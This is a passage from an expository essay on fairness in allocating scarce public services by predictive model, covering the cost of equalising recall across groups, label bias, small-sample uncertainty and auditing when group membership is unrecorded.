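| Programme | What the model predicts | Places | Groups | Prevalence | Test cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
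| Johnson County, mental health outreach | A jail booking within 12 months | 500 | Race and ethnicity | 12% | 10 |
| San Jose, housing inspections | A violation within a year | 500 | Neighbourhoods with median income above or below $55,000 | 43% | 9 |
| El Salvador, support for students | Not returning to school next year | 10,000 | Over-age students and others | 25% | 5 |
| DonorsChoose, advice on projects | Missing the funding target within four months | 1,000 | Poorer and richer schools | 24% | 10 |

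The Johnson County pool consisted of residents with a history of mental health need who had left jail within the previous three years. The El Salvador analysis covered the state of San Salvador, with about 300,000 students a year, and counted students as over-age if they were at least two standard deviations older than the average for their grade. The San Jose model predicted well both on archived data and in a four-month field trial in 2017. In three of the programmes, the models were right about twice as often as a random draw would have been, and in Johnson County the model was right more than four times as often.

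Rodolfa and colleagues set each group's number of places using one cohort and applied it to the next. This greatly reduced the recall gaps, which had ranged from 50% to 250%, and changed average precision by no more than one percentage point in any programme. One point is five people in Johnson County and 100 students in El Salvador, where roughly 5,000 of the 10,000 students on the list would drop out.

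They also used t-tests to check whether the differences in precision were larger than chance would readily produce, and found no significant change (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). These tests add little, because with only five to ten cohorts per programme they can easily miss a real loss. Successive cohorts also contain many of the same people or buildings, so they provide less information than the same number of independent trials. To show that two rules perform equally well, an analyst would have to decide beforehand how small a loss must be not to matter, then show that the plausible range of losses lies below that limit. The small measured changes are better evidence than the p-values, though they still leave room for a loss of a few people per list.

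In a separate experiment in Johnson County, covering a single period, Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted every model they had trained, good and bad. Precision fell by 0.06 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. On a list of 500, the average loss is about a third of a person and the standard deviation is about four people. Presumably some of the adjusted lists did better than the originals. Picking the highest scores finds the most true positives only if a score corresponds to the same risk in every group. If a model underestimates the risk in one group, giving that group more places can raise precision.

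### Why a large gap can be cheap to close

Rodolfa and colleagues hypothesised that the losses were so small because a programme with few places has a high cut-off, and people in need are common just above and just below it. When the programme replaces somebody from one group with somebody from another, it is therefore usually swapping one person in need for another.

A little arithmetic makes this more exact. Suppose that equalising recall moves d places from group A to group B. Then

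true positives lost = d × (share in need among the people dropped − share in need among the people added).

A large recall gap usually means that many places have to move, but the loss is still small if the two shares are close.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people in need and a programme has 500 places. In group A, the person with the highest score has an 80% chance of being in need, and the chance falls by one percentage point for every 20 people down the list. Group B's list starts at 70% and falls at the same rate. Each cell in the table lists group A first.

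| Rule | Places | True positives | Recall | Chance of need at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 350 and 150 | 249 and 99 | 24.9% and 9.9% | 62.5% and 62.5% |
| Equal recall | 230 and 270 | 171 and 171 | 17.1% and 17.1% | 68.5% and 56.5% |

Before the gap in recall is closed, people in need in group A are two and a half times as likely to get a place as those in group B. Closing it moves 120 places from group A to group B, and the programme reaches about seven fewer people in need, a 2% drop from 349. The loss is small because 65.5% of the 120 people dropped from group A are in need, compared with 59.5% of the 120 people added from group B.

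The early exchanges lose almost no true positives. Ranking by score sets the same cut-off for both groups, so the last person selected in group A and the first person passed over in group B are about equally likely to be in need. Each further exchange loses slightly more than the one before, because the two cut-offs move apart. Exchanging the first 60 places loses fewer than two true positives, and exchanging the next 60 loses more than five. A programme that would accept a recall ratio of 0.8 could stop after about 90 places and lose four true positives.

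Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Exposure*, prove a general version of this for a different allocation problem, in which a platform decides which of its users an automated agent should contact. The loss from moving one more contact from one group to the other depends on the gap between the two groups' willingness at their cut-offs, not on the gap between their averages. Equalising recall can therefore mean reaching only slightly fewer people, even when the two groups have quite different average risks.

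The hypothesis requires people in need to be common near the cut-off in both groups. Rodolfa and colleagues recognised this, and warned that equalising recall could mean reaching far fewer people in need where the records are much less informative about one group than about another. They also expected this loss to grow with the size of the programme, because further down the ranking a programme has to add more people to raise recall by the same amount. They found no sign of this in Johnson County, where precision with and without the adjustment was essentially identical for every number of places they tried.

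### When the model knows much less about one group

Bachmat and Livni Navon study the situation that Rodolfa and colleagues warned about. They describe the difference between the groups with a condition they call tail dominance. Group 1 has tail dominance over group 2 above a score t if, for every score r that is at least t,

Pr(score > r | group 1) ≥ Pr(score > r | group 2).

At any common cut-off in this range, the share of group 1 above the cut-off is at least as large as the share of group 2. This can be true even if group 1 does not have more people in need. If one group has long, detailed records and the other has hardly any, the model can separate high from low risks in the first but gives nearly everybody in the second a score close to the average. Bachmat and Livni Navon simulated two groups of equal size whose scores centred on 5% but varied more widely in one group. With places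 for 1% of the population, more than 80% of the people above the cut-off came from the group with the wider spread.

Because of tail dominance, equal recall can go beyond demographic parity and select a larger share of group 2 than of group 1 when both groups have the same prevalence. If the programme selects the same share of each group and ranks those selected by score, each person from group 1 has a score at least as high as the person at the same point in group 2's list. If the scores are also calibrated, meaning that 30% of the people with a score of 30% are in need, and likewise for other scores, then group 1's list contains at least as many people in need. Recall is therefore at least as high in group 1, and the programme has to move places to group 2 to close any gap. The proof also requires both cut-offs to lie in the range where tail dominance holds.

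Equal recall gives the extra places to the group where each place is less likely to reach someone in need. Suppose a programme has 90 places and two groups of 10,000 people, each with 1,000 in need. In group A, the model can identify at least 90 people with an 80% chance of being in need. In group B, the model has no useful information, so everyone has the same 10% score.

| Rule | Places in A and B | People in need reached in A and B | Recall in A and B |
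|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 90 and 0 | 72 and 0 | 7.2% and 0% |
| Equal recall | 10 and 80 | 8 and 8 | 0.8% and 0.8% |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 45 and 45 | 36 and 4.5 | 3.6% and 0.45% |

Equal recall reaches 16 people in need instead of 72. For each additional person it reaches in group B, it reaches eight fewer in group A. The formula gives the same loss of 56 people, which is the 80 places moved multiplied by the difference of 70 percentage points.

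Each place moved loses 0.7 of a true positive, whereas in the example with 500 places the first moves lost little. Accepting a slightly unequal result therefore helps very little. With 12 places in group A and 78 in group B, the recall ratio is 0.81 and the programme reaches about 17 people.

The loss can also be large when a model has some ability to predict need in both groups. In another of Bachmat and Livni Navon's simulations, about 23 people in every 10,000 were in need in each of two equal-sized groups, and the programme had places for 100 people in every 10,000. Scores in one group had ten times the variance of scores in the other. Ranking by score gave the higher-variance group all the places and reached an average of 1.6 people in need per 10,000. Equal recall gave that group slightly more than a quarter of the places and reached 1.1, a loss of about 30%. Bachmat and Livni Navon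 also derive a minimum loss that holds under certain conditions and grows as the less predictable group's cut-off score approaches zero.

### Two weaker rules and their guarantees

One alternative Bachmat and Livni Navon consider is proportional fairness, an old idea from research on dividing resources. For two groups of equal size, it chooses the list with the largest product of the groups' true positives. In the 90-place example, ranking by score gives a product of 72 × 0 = 0, and equal recall gives 8 × 8 = 64. An even split of the places gives the largest possible product, 36 × 4.5 = 162. The rule leaves a group with no true positives only when this is unavoidable, but it allows a percentage loss in one group only if the percentage gain in the other is at least as large.

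When the groups differ in size, proportional fairness weights each one by its share of the population. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that this amounts to maximising the logarithm of the total number of true positives minus a penalty. The penalty grows as the groups' shares of the true positives move away from their shares of the population, regardless of their shares of the people in need. If two groups of equal size have 600 and 400 people in need, the model is perfect and there are 100 places, proportional fairness gives each group 50. Recall is then 8.3% in the needier group and 12.5% in the other. Proportional fairness may therefore not produce recall parity even when parity would reach just as many people in need.

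Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, with two groups of equal size, proportional fairness keeps at least half of the true positives that ranking by score would give, minus a small allowance for badly calibrated scores. If the sizes differ, the guaranteed fraction is the population share of the group that ranking by score favours, so it is only a tenth if that group makes up a tenth of the pool.

Under Bachmat and Livni Navon's own proposal, achievable equal opportunity, each group in the 90-place example could have at most 72 and 9 true positives respectively. The even split reaches half of each maximum, about 40 people in total, or 56% of the unconstrained number. The guarantee of 1/m for m groups does not depend on their sizes, and Bachmat and Livni Navon show by example that no better one is possible. The guarantee weakens as the number of groups grows, and is only a fifth for a programme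 with five ethnic groups.

In the 90-place example, a person in need in group A is eight times as likely to get a place as one in group B under both rules, which fails any reasonable test of recall parity. The rules reduce the loss in people reached only by allowing unequal recall, and they allow more of it the worse the model predicts for one group. Anyone who adopts either rule has to be willing to defend this inequality to the people in group B.

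### Does scarcity make equal recall cheaper?

Rodolfa and colleagues thought that tight capacity limited the loss in people reached. Goethals and colleagues tested this directly and found that the effect of capacity varied from one data set to another.

Goethals and colleagues begin with some simple limits. When capacity is fixed, a fairness rule can at most replace everyone who had a place, so it cannot change accuracy by more than the selection rate, or recall by more than the selection rate divided by prevalence. For a programme the size of the one in Los Angeles, recall could fall by at most 0.8 percentage points. This limit is low only because the programme reaches so few people to start with. A programme of that size could lose every true positive and stay within it. Goethals and colleagues also note that the same reasoning gives no useful limit on the loss of precision when few people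 are selected. The loss therefore has to be measured against the people the programme would have reached, as precision does when the number of places is fixed.

They then calculated the loss of precision on six data sets at every selection rate from 1% to 100%. The outcomes included having a high income, passing the bar exam and having skin cancer, so most are not needs that a public programme would serve. Averaged over all selection rates, equal recall lowered precision by 0 to 1.4 percentage points. The loss varied a good deal with the selection rate. It was largest at low rates in four of the data sets, at medium rates in a Dutch census and at high rates in the bar exam records.

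Goethals and colleagues partly agree with Rodolfa and colleagues. They found that when places are scarce, a programme with equal recall can reach almost as many people in need as one without it, but only if prevalence is much higher than the selection rate and the model is good enough. At least two of the four programmes easily met the prevalence condition. El Salvador had 10,000 places for about 75,000 students who would drop out, and San Jose had 500 inspections for roughly 1,900 buildings with violations.

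To find out what affects how many fewer people a programme reaches under equal recall, they altered the income data one feature at a time, with women as the disadvantaged group. Adding random noise to everybody's records made the model worse but reduced this loss, because it brought the groups' results closer together. Adding noise only to women's records increased the loss, and did so faster for equal recall than for demographic parity, which ignores how well the model predicts for each group. The loss was smaller when the disadvantaged group was smaller, since fewer places had to move, and when the groups differed less in prevalence.

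On the dating platform, the loss also grows as the share of users who can be contacted shrinks. Leshchikova and colleagues used a survey of 2,499 users, in which women were less willing than men to hear from another person's automated agent. Giving men and women the same chance of being contacted reduced the number of welcome contacts by 0.2% when the platform could contact half of its users, by 0.6% when it could contact a quarter and by 2.3% when it could contact a tenth. This tests equal contact rates rather than equal recall, but the loss comes from the same kind of exchange at the two cut-offs.

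Scarcity can increase or reduce the number of people in need whom a programme misses by equalising recall. Having fewer places raises the cut-off, so a larger share of the people near it are in need. If this happens in both groups, each exchange of places between them loses fewer people in need. But a higher cut-off may also reach scores that only one group has. In the 90-place example, group A has people with an 80% chance of being in need, but no cut-off in group B finds people with more than a 10% chance. If that programme had thousands of places, it would run out of people with an 80% chance in group A, and the difference between the groups at the cut-off would shrink.

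### A stricter rule with a fixed number of loans

*Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning* (Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia, 2019) gives further evidence that a programme with fixed capacity can follow a fairness rule and still reach only slightly fewer of the people it is meant for. It examines how many good borrowers a lender with a fixed number of loans would reach under equalized odds. Any list that satisfies equalized odds also has equal recall, so the best list with equal recall reaches at least as many good borrowers as the best list with equalized odds.

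Using credit scores for 174,047 people in four racial groups, Gölz and colleagues found that equalized odds reduced the number of good borrowers reached by less than 3.5%, however many loans were available. In Hardt, Price and Srebro's study of similar data, the same rule cost the lender about a fifth of its profit. That lender could choose how many loans to make and lost heavily on each default, whereas Gölz and colleagues fixed the number of loans and counted only the good borrowers reached.

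About 70% of the people in the data did not default, so even handing out loans by lottery would have lost no more than 30% of the good borrowers. Any sensible rule would have kept most of them, so we can infer little from the result about programmes where only one person in twenty is in need.

Gölz and colleagues also asked whether equalized odds is compatible with three principles from the theory of fair division. They proved that a programme already meeting equalized odds can satisfy one of them without reaching fewer people in need. This principle requires that when a programme gains places, nobody's chance of getting one falls. The merge has the same property for recall parity, because it makes a longer list by adding people to the end of a shorter one.

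The other principles are much harder to satisfy. One requires that nobody who stays in the pool be worse off when others leave, because fewer people are then competing for the same places. Gölz and colleagues prove that any rule satisfying both this principle and equalized odds must sometimes reach only a tiny fraction of the people that equalized odds alone would reach. On the credit data, such a rule would do little better than a lottery.

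Equal recall breaks this principle too. Suppose that in the 90-place example half of group B moves away, but everyone with a place stays. Group B now has 500 people in need instead of 1,000, so each person served there raises its recall by twice as much. Equal recall now gives group A 18 places and group B 72, down from 80. Eight people in group B lose their places because their neighbours left. A city would find this hard to explain, although it follows from giving each group a share that depends on its need.

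The remaining principle, consistency, requires that if some people leave and take their places with them, running the rule again on everybody else gives the same result as before. A rule that satisfied both consistency and equalized odds across racial groups would also be fair between races among women alone, or among older people alone. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the only such rule gives everybody the same chance. Most of their argument uses only equal true positive rates, so it carries over to recall parity. A consistent rule with equal recall would have to give the same chance to everybody whose score is above zero. A programme that uses its model at all therefore cannot promise that equal recall across races will hold within every smaller group.

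### What to measure before adopting the rule

Prevalence roughly limits how many fewer people in need a programme can reach under equal recall. If the model does no worse than chance in a group, that group's places will go to people in need at least as often as they would in a lottery. Suppose that two groups have the same size and the same need, that precision in the first is L times prevalence, and that the model does no better than chance in the second. Equal recall then keeps a fraction 2 / (L + 1) of the true positives that the programme would have had by giving every place to the first group.

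| Precision in the well-predicted group | True positives kept under equal recall |
|---|---|
| 2 times prevalence | 67% |
| 5 times prevalence | 33% |
| 8 times prevalence | 22% |
| 16 times prevalence | 12% |

Precision was about twice prevalence in San Jose, El Salvador and DonorsChoose, and nearly five times prevalence in Johnson County. The first three are not very demanding tests, because with two such groups, equal recall would have kept about two-thirds of the true positives even if the model had no useful information about one of them. Los Angeles is a stronger test because precision was about 16 times prevalence, so the potential loss was far greater. Yet equal recall reduced the 109 true positives by only about three. The model evidently had enough information about people in every group to find others at high risk just below the cut-off.

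The size of the recall gap is a poor predictor of how many fewer people in need a programme will reach if it equalises recall. In the example with 500 places, one group's recall was two and a half times the other's, and equalising them reduced the true positives by 2%. Goethals and colleagues likewise found a capacity at which ranking the income data by score was very unfair but equalising recall barely changed precision. Overall measures of how well the model predicts for each group can also mislead, because they cover the whole ranking and the programme uses only the top of it.

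The effect on the number of people in need who are reached depends on how common need is near each group's cut-off. An analyst can run the merge on a past cohort, list the people it would drop and the people it would add, and compare the share in need on the two lists. The comparison should use recorded outcomes rather than scores, because a badly calibrated model can give two people the same score when their risks differ. If the lists are short, the analyst should combine several cohorts, because one person on a list of 20 changes the share by five percentage points.

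If 65% of the people a programme dropped and 60% of those it added were in need, it would reach one fewer person in need for every 20 places it moved, and could adopt equal recall without much debate. If the shares were 80% and 10%, it would reach 14 fewer. Officials should see the figure for their own programme before they decide whether to equalise recall, accept a weaker rule or spend money on better records for the group whose need the model cannot predict.

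## Can a running programme know its own recall?

An agency that runs the merge on an old cohort can calculate recall exactly, because the records show who turned out to be in need and nobody in them had yet received help. Once the programme is running, the same calculation can be badly wrong. Recall in a group depends on how many of its members are in need, including people the programme had no contact with, and the agency may have no reliable way to count them.

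### When the help works

Johnson County's outreach aims to prevent the jail booking that the model predicts. If someone receives help and is not booked, the records do not show whether the help worked or the model was wrong. Rodolfa and colleagues describe the same difficulty with job training. When a trainee finds a job, nobody can tell whether the trainee would have found one anyway.

The resulting error can be large. In the table, two groups each have 1,000 people who would have a booking if nobody helped them. The programme reaches 100 of them in each group, so true recall is 10% in both.

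| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would have a booking without help | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, people served | 100 | 100 |
| Bookings that the help prevents | 80 | 20 |
| People with a recorded booking | 920 | 980 |
| Of these, people served | 20 | 80 |
| Recall according to the records | 2.2% | 8.2% |

People in need in group A had the same chance of a place as those in group B, and the help prevented four times as many bookings among them. An auditor who relied on the records would conclude that they had about a quarter of the chance. If the agency ran the merge on these records, it would move places from group B to group A to close a gap that does not exist.

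Los Angeles avoids this problem because the office uses a plan only after the predicted event, when the person already counts as being in need. A plan from an earlier period may stop someone from coming back, but then there is no new case for the office to respond to.

A preventive programme can recover the missing information by leaving some people out at random. In the table, the help distorts the number of people in need by only 2% to 8%, because most of them never got a place, but it distorts the number of true positives by 20% to 80%. The agency therefore mainly needs to know what would have happened to the people it served, and it can estimate this from similar people who were left out at random.

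For example, an agency with 250 places for each of two groups could list the 300 highest scorers in each and fill the places by lottery. If 30 of the 50 people left out in one group later have a booking, then about 60% of those served would probably have had one without the programme, which makes about 150 true positives. Because only 50 people were left out, the 95% interval is wide, from about 116 to 184. Pooling four such rounds would roughly halve its width if conditions stayed the same.

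The holdout leaves no place empty, so it only modestly reduces the number of people in need who are served. If 62% of the top 250 are in need and 50% of the next 50, a lottery among all 300 reaches, on average, five fewer people in need in each group than serving the top 250 would. Staff may still find it hard to turn away the person at the top of the list. They could exempt some people from the lottery, but the agency would then learn nothing about those people from the holdout. The agency could also use the holdout to learn whether the help works, which it needs to know anyway.

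### Who would have benefited?

A holdout measures need as the outcome a person would have had without help. Some programmes aim instead to select people whose outcome the help would change. A job-training scheme, for example, does little for a person who will stay unemployed with or without it. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, define recall for such programmes as the share selected among "responders", the people who would get the good outcome with help but not without it. They prove that even data from a randomised trial generally cannot determine this recall.

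Nobody can observe the same person both with and without training. If 40% of trainees in a trial find work, compared with 30% of the control group, training may have got 10% of people into work and harmed nobody. It could also have got 40% into work and kept another 30% out of it, for instance by taking up time they would have spent looking for a job. Both cases produce the same trial results, however many people take part, but the number of responders, which is the denominator of recall, is four times as large in the second.

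If the help never harms anyone, the problem disappears. The number of responders then equals the net gain in good outcomes, so

recall = (share selected × average effect among those selected) / average effect in the whole group.

Suppose the programme selects 100 people from a group of 1,000. If a trial suggests that training would raise the number in work by 30 among those selected and by 70 among the other 900, recall is 30 / (30 + 70), or 30%.

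Kallus and Zhou also calculate how far recall could be from this figure if some people are harmed. The number of responders is the net gain plus the number harmed. If training could harm up to 2% of people of any kind, there are 30 to 32 responders among those selected and 70 to 88 among the rest. Recall is then between 25% (30 out of 118) and 31% (32 out of 102). If it could harm up to 10%, the range widens to between 16% and 36%. The trial cannot show which limit is right, so the agency has to justify one using what it knows about the training.

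Kallus and Zhou applied the method to a French trial of counselling for job seekers, using data on about 7,950 people in either a public programme or the control group. The programme raised employment by only 2.3 percentage points on average. With so few responders, allowing for even a little harm made the bounds wide. They found little or no gap in recall by nationality or sex. But among job seekers who would have benefited, those over 26 seemed up to 10 percentage points less likely to be selected than younger ones.

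Most agencies would do better to start with the simpler definition, recall among people in need, because they can measure it with a holdout. But if a trial shows that the help works much better in one group than in another, the groups may have equal recall among people in need and still have very unequal recall among those who would benefit.

### Need that nobody recorded

Neither a holdout nor a trial helps if the records miss some of the need. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call systematic error in the recorded outcome "label bias". Arrests are a standard example. The paper cites research in Seattle which found that black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than white people who did the same, because of where the police concentrated their resources. Service records have a similar weakness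 because they include only people who received a service.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people in need, and half of the need in group B goes unrecorded. The programme's staff confirm the need of everyone they serve.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with recorded need | 1,000 | 500 |
| People in need who get a place | 100 | 50 |
| Measured recall | 10% | 10% |
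| True recall | 10% | 5% |

The audit shows perfect parity, although people in need in group B have half the chance of a place. The merge would keep this division and undo any attempt to improve it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the formula behind the example. If the records capture all the need among people selected, measured recall equals true recall multiplied by the ratio of real to recorded need, which is 2 in group B.

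Under-recording does not always have this effect. More generally,

measured recall = true recall × (share of need recorded among people selected / share of need recorded in the whole group).

If the records miss half of the need in group B among selected and unselected people alike, the errors cancel and measured recall is correct. In practice the errors often will not cancel, because staff discover needs when they meet people, and a model trained on arrests tends to select people whom the police already watch closely and whose next offence is also more likely to be recorded. Los Angeles can avoid much of this by defining need as a new booking, but its recall then describes only people with new bookings, not everyone with the same troubles.

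The best-known case of label bias comes from American healthcare. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had records for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted each patient's cost of care.

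Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the score looked fair as a prediction of cost. But with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average, partly because they had more trouble getting care. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above this score with sicker black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. This raised the black share of those identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

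Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment, but they corrected little of the under-enrolment of Black patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores. The share would have been 26.9% if the hospital had enrolled the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score. An agency therefore cannot assume that its caseworkers will notice need that its records miss.

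The most direct remedy is to predict and measure something closer to need. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same hospital's data. Among patients with the highest 3% of scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% were Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. They also used laboratory results, such as blood sugar, to check how sick patients were. This worked only because the extra care had not changed those results much in the year they studied, as they established with several tests. If the care had improved the results, they would have understated how much patients needed it, as happens in preventive outreach.

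Checking a better measure need not be a large task. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that used a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as labels for the same healthcare problem. An agency could likewise pay for careful assessments of a random sample of people to see how much need its records miss in each group.

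If even that is impossible, it may still be able to estimate the recall ratio. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) presents a method for estimating how common an under-recorded condition is in one group relative to another. It assumes that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition whichever group they belong to, and that within each group every case has the same chance of a diagnosis. If doctors then record the condition half as often in group B among people with the same symptoms, the analyst should double group B's count relative to group A's. The true rate in either group remains unknown, because group A's records may be incomplete too. But the recall ratio requires only relative need:

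recall ratio = (ratio of true positives) / (ratio of people in need).

In the example, 50 / 100 divided by 1 gives the correct ratio of 0.5. The estimate depends on the assumption about symptoms, which may fail if, say, one group waits until it is sicker to see a doctor.

Bad labels also affect the model. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that flipping even a small share of one group's labels can worsen the gap in recall. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that leaving information out can help. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since each was more likely to lead to an arrest. But a model given the neighbourhood will predict more arrests for them. Without it, the model predicts arrests less well but may predict offending better. Whether it does depends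 on how closely the neighbourhood is related to offending, which cannot be determined from the arrest records.

An agency that ignores label bias may even believe a gap between groups is shrinking when it is growing. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a study of software that outlines objects in pictures, calls this the "biased ruler effect". When the corruption of one group's labels rose from 50% to 75% in a set of face photographs, the measured gap in performance fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

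### What thirty people can show

Even with perfect records, a short list contains few true positives. Suppose that a programme reaches 30 people in need in one group and 40 in another, and that the groups have equal numbers in need. The recall ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths test. When most people in need go unserved, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√(1/t_1 + 1/t_2),

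where t_1 and t_2 are the true positives in each group. Here it is 0.24, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.47 to 1.20. The programme may be strongly skewed against the first group or slightly skewed in its favour.

The agency has a record of whom it served, so this uncertainty is about the selection rule. If need was recorded correctly, the agency knows that ten more people in need got help in the second group than in the first. But it cannot tell whether the same rule would produce a similar gap next time, and therefore whether it should change the rule.

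Pooling several periods narrows the interval. With the same recalls over four periods, the counts would be 120 and 160, and the interval would run from 0.59 to 0.95. That would take two years in Los Angeles and longer in a programme that follows people for a year. The interval narrows less if the same people keep reappearing in the pool.

An agency needs about 140 true positives in one group and 175 in the other to distinguish a recall ratio of 0.8 from parity. With those numbers it would detect a real gap of that size only half the time, and detecting it four times out of five would take about twice as many. The whole Los Angeles list had only 109 true positives. At most 15 of them were white people, and that small number alone makes any ratio involving white people uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction.

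Small numbers may also explain why Rodolfa and colleagues found such variable results for Hispanic people in Johnson County. The model's precision there implies roughly 290 true positives on a list of 500. If 11% of those were Hispanic, the same as the Hispanic share of each cohort, that would be about 32 people. With so few, chance alone could move their recall ratio between about 0.7 and 1.4 even under perfect parity.

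Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller. If Los Angeles divided its 109 true positives among four ethnic groups, two sexes and two age bands, each of the 16 combinations would have about seven. With two groups of seven, the interval for a measured ratio of exactly 1 runs from 0.35 to 2.85. An analyst who checks all 16 combinations will almost certainly find some alarming ratios that are due to chance. It is better to choose in advance a few combinations where there is some reason to expect a problem, and follow them over several years. For the others, the agency can only report that it does not yet know whether recall is equal.

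### Last year's numbers

Pooling assumes that conditions stay the same, but they may change. Rodolfa and colleagues warned Los Angeles that changes in the law or in social conditions could reduce both precision and fairness, and recommended continuing evaluation.

That evaluation always comes late. If the prediction covers 12 months, an agency that draws up a list in January 2026 has to rely on the pool from January 2025. By the time it knows how the new list performed, it may have drawn up several more using the old division of places.

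The agency therefore has to decide how much history to use. An average over several cohorts is less noisy than a single cohort but slower to reflect change. Suppose that need in one group is 1,000 for two years and then rises to 1,500. The three-year average is 1,167, so an agency that relied on it would underestimate the latest need by 22% and give the group too few places.

The agency can avoid part of this dilemma, because equal recall depends on two counts, and the number of people in need is much less noisy than the number of true positives. If each person's need is an independent chance event, a count of 1,000 people in need typically varies by about 3%, whereas a count of 40 true positives varies by about 16%. So it makes sense to estimate each group's need from the latest cohort, but to pool several cohorts when estimating how many people in need appear near the top of the group's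 ranking. This works less well after a sudden change, since the model's precision may have changed too.

An agency can also get an earlier warning by counting bookings after three months instead of twelve. If one group's share of bookings has risen sharply, its share of the need has probably risen too. But a new policing campaign can also raise a group's share of bookings, so staff should find out what caused the rise before they move any places.

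### When nobody recorded the group

All of this assumes that the agency knows which group each person belongs to, and often it doesn't. American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, and health insurers lack the information for most of their members. France and many other European countries do not collect racial statistics, as *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes. Even Los Angeles's records included people of unknown race or ethnicity, and the unadjusted top 150 under-represented them as well as Hispanic people. If many of the people in the unknown group were Hispanic, the true Hispanic shortfall may have been larger than measured.

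Auditors commonly infer race from names and addresses. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the census share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts these shares for where the person lives. If 60% of people with a surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, but a member of group A is three times as likely as a member of group B to live in that area, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for group B and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for group A, so the person has a one-in-three chance of belonging to group B. Regulators have relied on the method, including in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) quotes a settlement that requires a version of it for auditing Meta's housing advertisements.

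The simplest way to use these probabilities is to assign everyone to their most likely group, which tends to make gaps look smaller. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people in need, with recalls of 10% and 5%, and the method puts 20% of each group in the other. The people labelled A will have a recall of 9% and those labelled B 6%, so the ratio appears to be 0.67 instead of 0.5. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, prove a similar result for regression, the usual tool in lending audits. Using voter records and car insurance premiums from North Carolina, they find that the error can also make gaps look larger, because the method's mistakes are related to the wealth and racial make-up of an area. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025), in *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, find that a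 version that also uses first names overstates the chance that non-white people are white.

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) instead counts each person fractionally. Somebody with a one-in-three chance of belonging to group B counts as a third of a person in that group, both among the true positives and among everyone in need. This gives the right recall if need and selection are unrelated to race among people with the same surname and address. But neighbours of different races may well have different needs, or get different treatment from the police.

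Without such an assumption, inferred race cannot determine the gap in recall. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove this in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* and calculate the full range of gaps consistent with the data. For example, suppose that 20 of the 100 people in a neighbourhood are in need, and that the programme selects five of those 20 and nobody else. The census gives the number of residents in group B but does not identify them.

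| Residents in group B | Possible recall in group B |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0% to 100% |
| 95 | 0% to 33% |
| 99 | 21% to 26% |

With 95 residents in group B, the five selected could be the five who belong to another group. We can rule out a recall of zero for group B only if the neighbourhood has fewer residents from other groups than true positives. Los Angeles had about one true positive for every 3,800 people in the pool, so hardly any neighbourhood would meet this condition. Kallus and colleagues likewise found wide ranges for mortgage lending when they inferred race from location or income, but narrow ones for a medical example in which genetic data predicted race very well.

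Further assumptions can make the range useful. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the US tax authority audits black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it neither records race nor uses it to choose whom to audit. According to Stanford HAI (2023), a university institute for AI research, they had access to about 148 million tax returns and checked their predictions of race against North Carolina voter records. The range is wide, but every value in it means that black taxpayers are audited more often. However, it compares selection rates, and measuring recall would also require knowing who was in need.

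Where the law allows it, a simpler remedy for a programme with a short list is to ask people which group they belong to. The recall ratio depends only on the groups' shares of the true positives and of everyone in need, so the agency could ask all 109 true positives and a random sample of 1,000 of the 18,374 people in need. If group B made up 40% of the sample but only 30 of the 109, the ratio of its recall to everyone else's would be 0.57, with a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.88. Asking all 18,374 would narrow the interval only to between 0.37 and 0.87, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 109. Getting answers may be harder, since people with a criminal case have good reason to be wary when a prosecutor's office asks about their race.

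## Is equal recall a fair way to share scarce help?

An agency that finds its recall is equal still has to explain why equal recall is worth having, since most people in need get nothing either way. The usual defence is that when a programme cannot help everyone who has a claim, people with equal claims should at least have equal chances.

### Claims and lotteries

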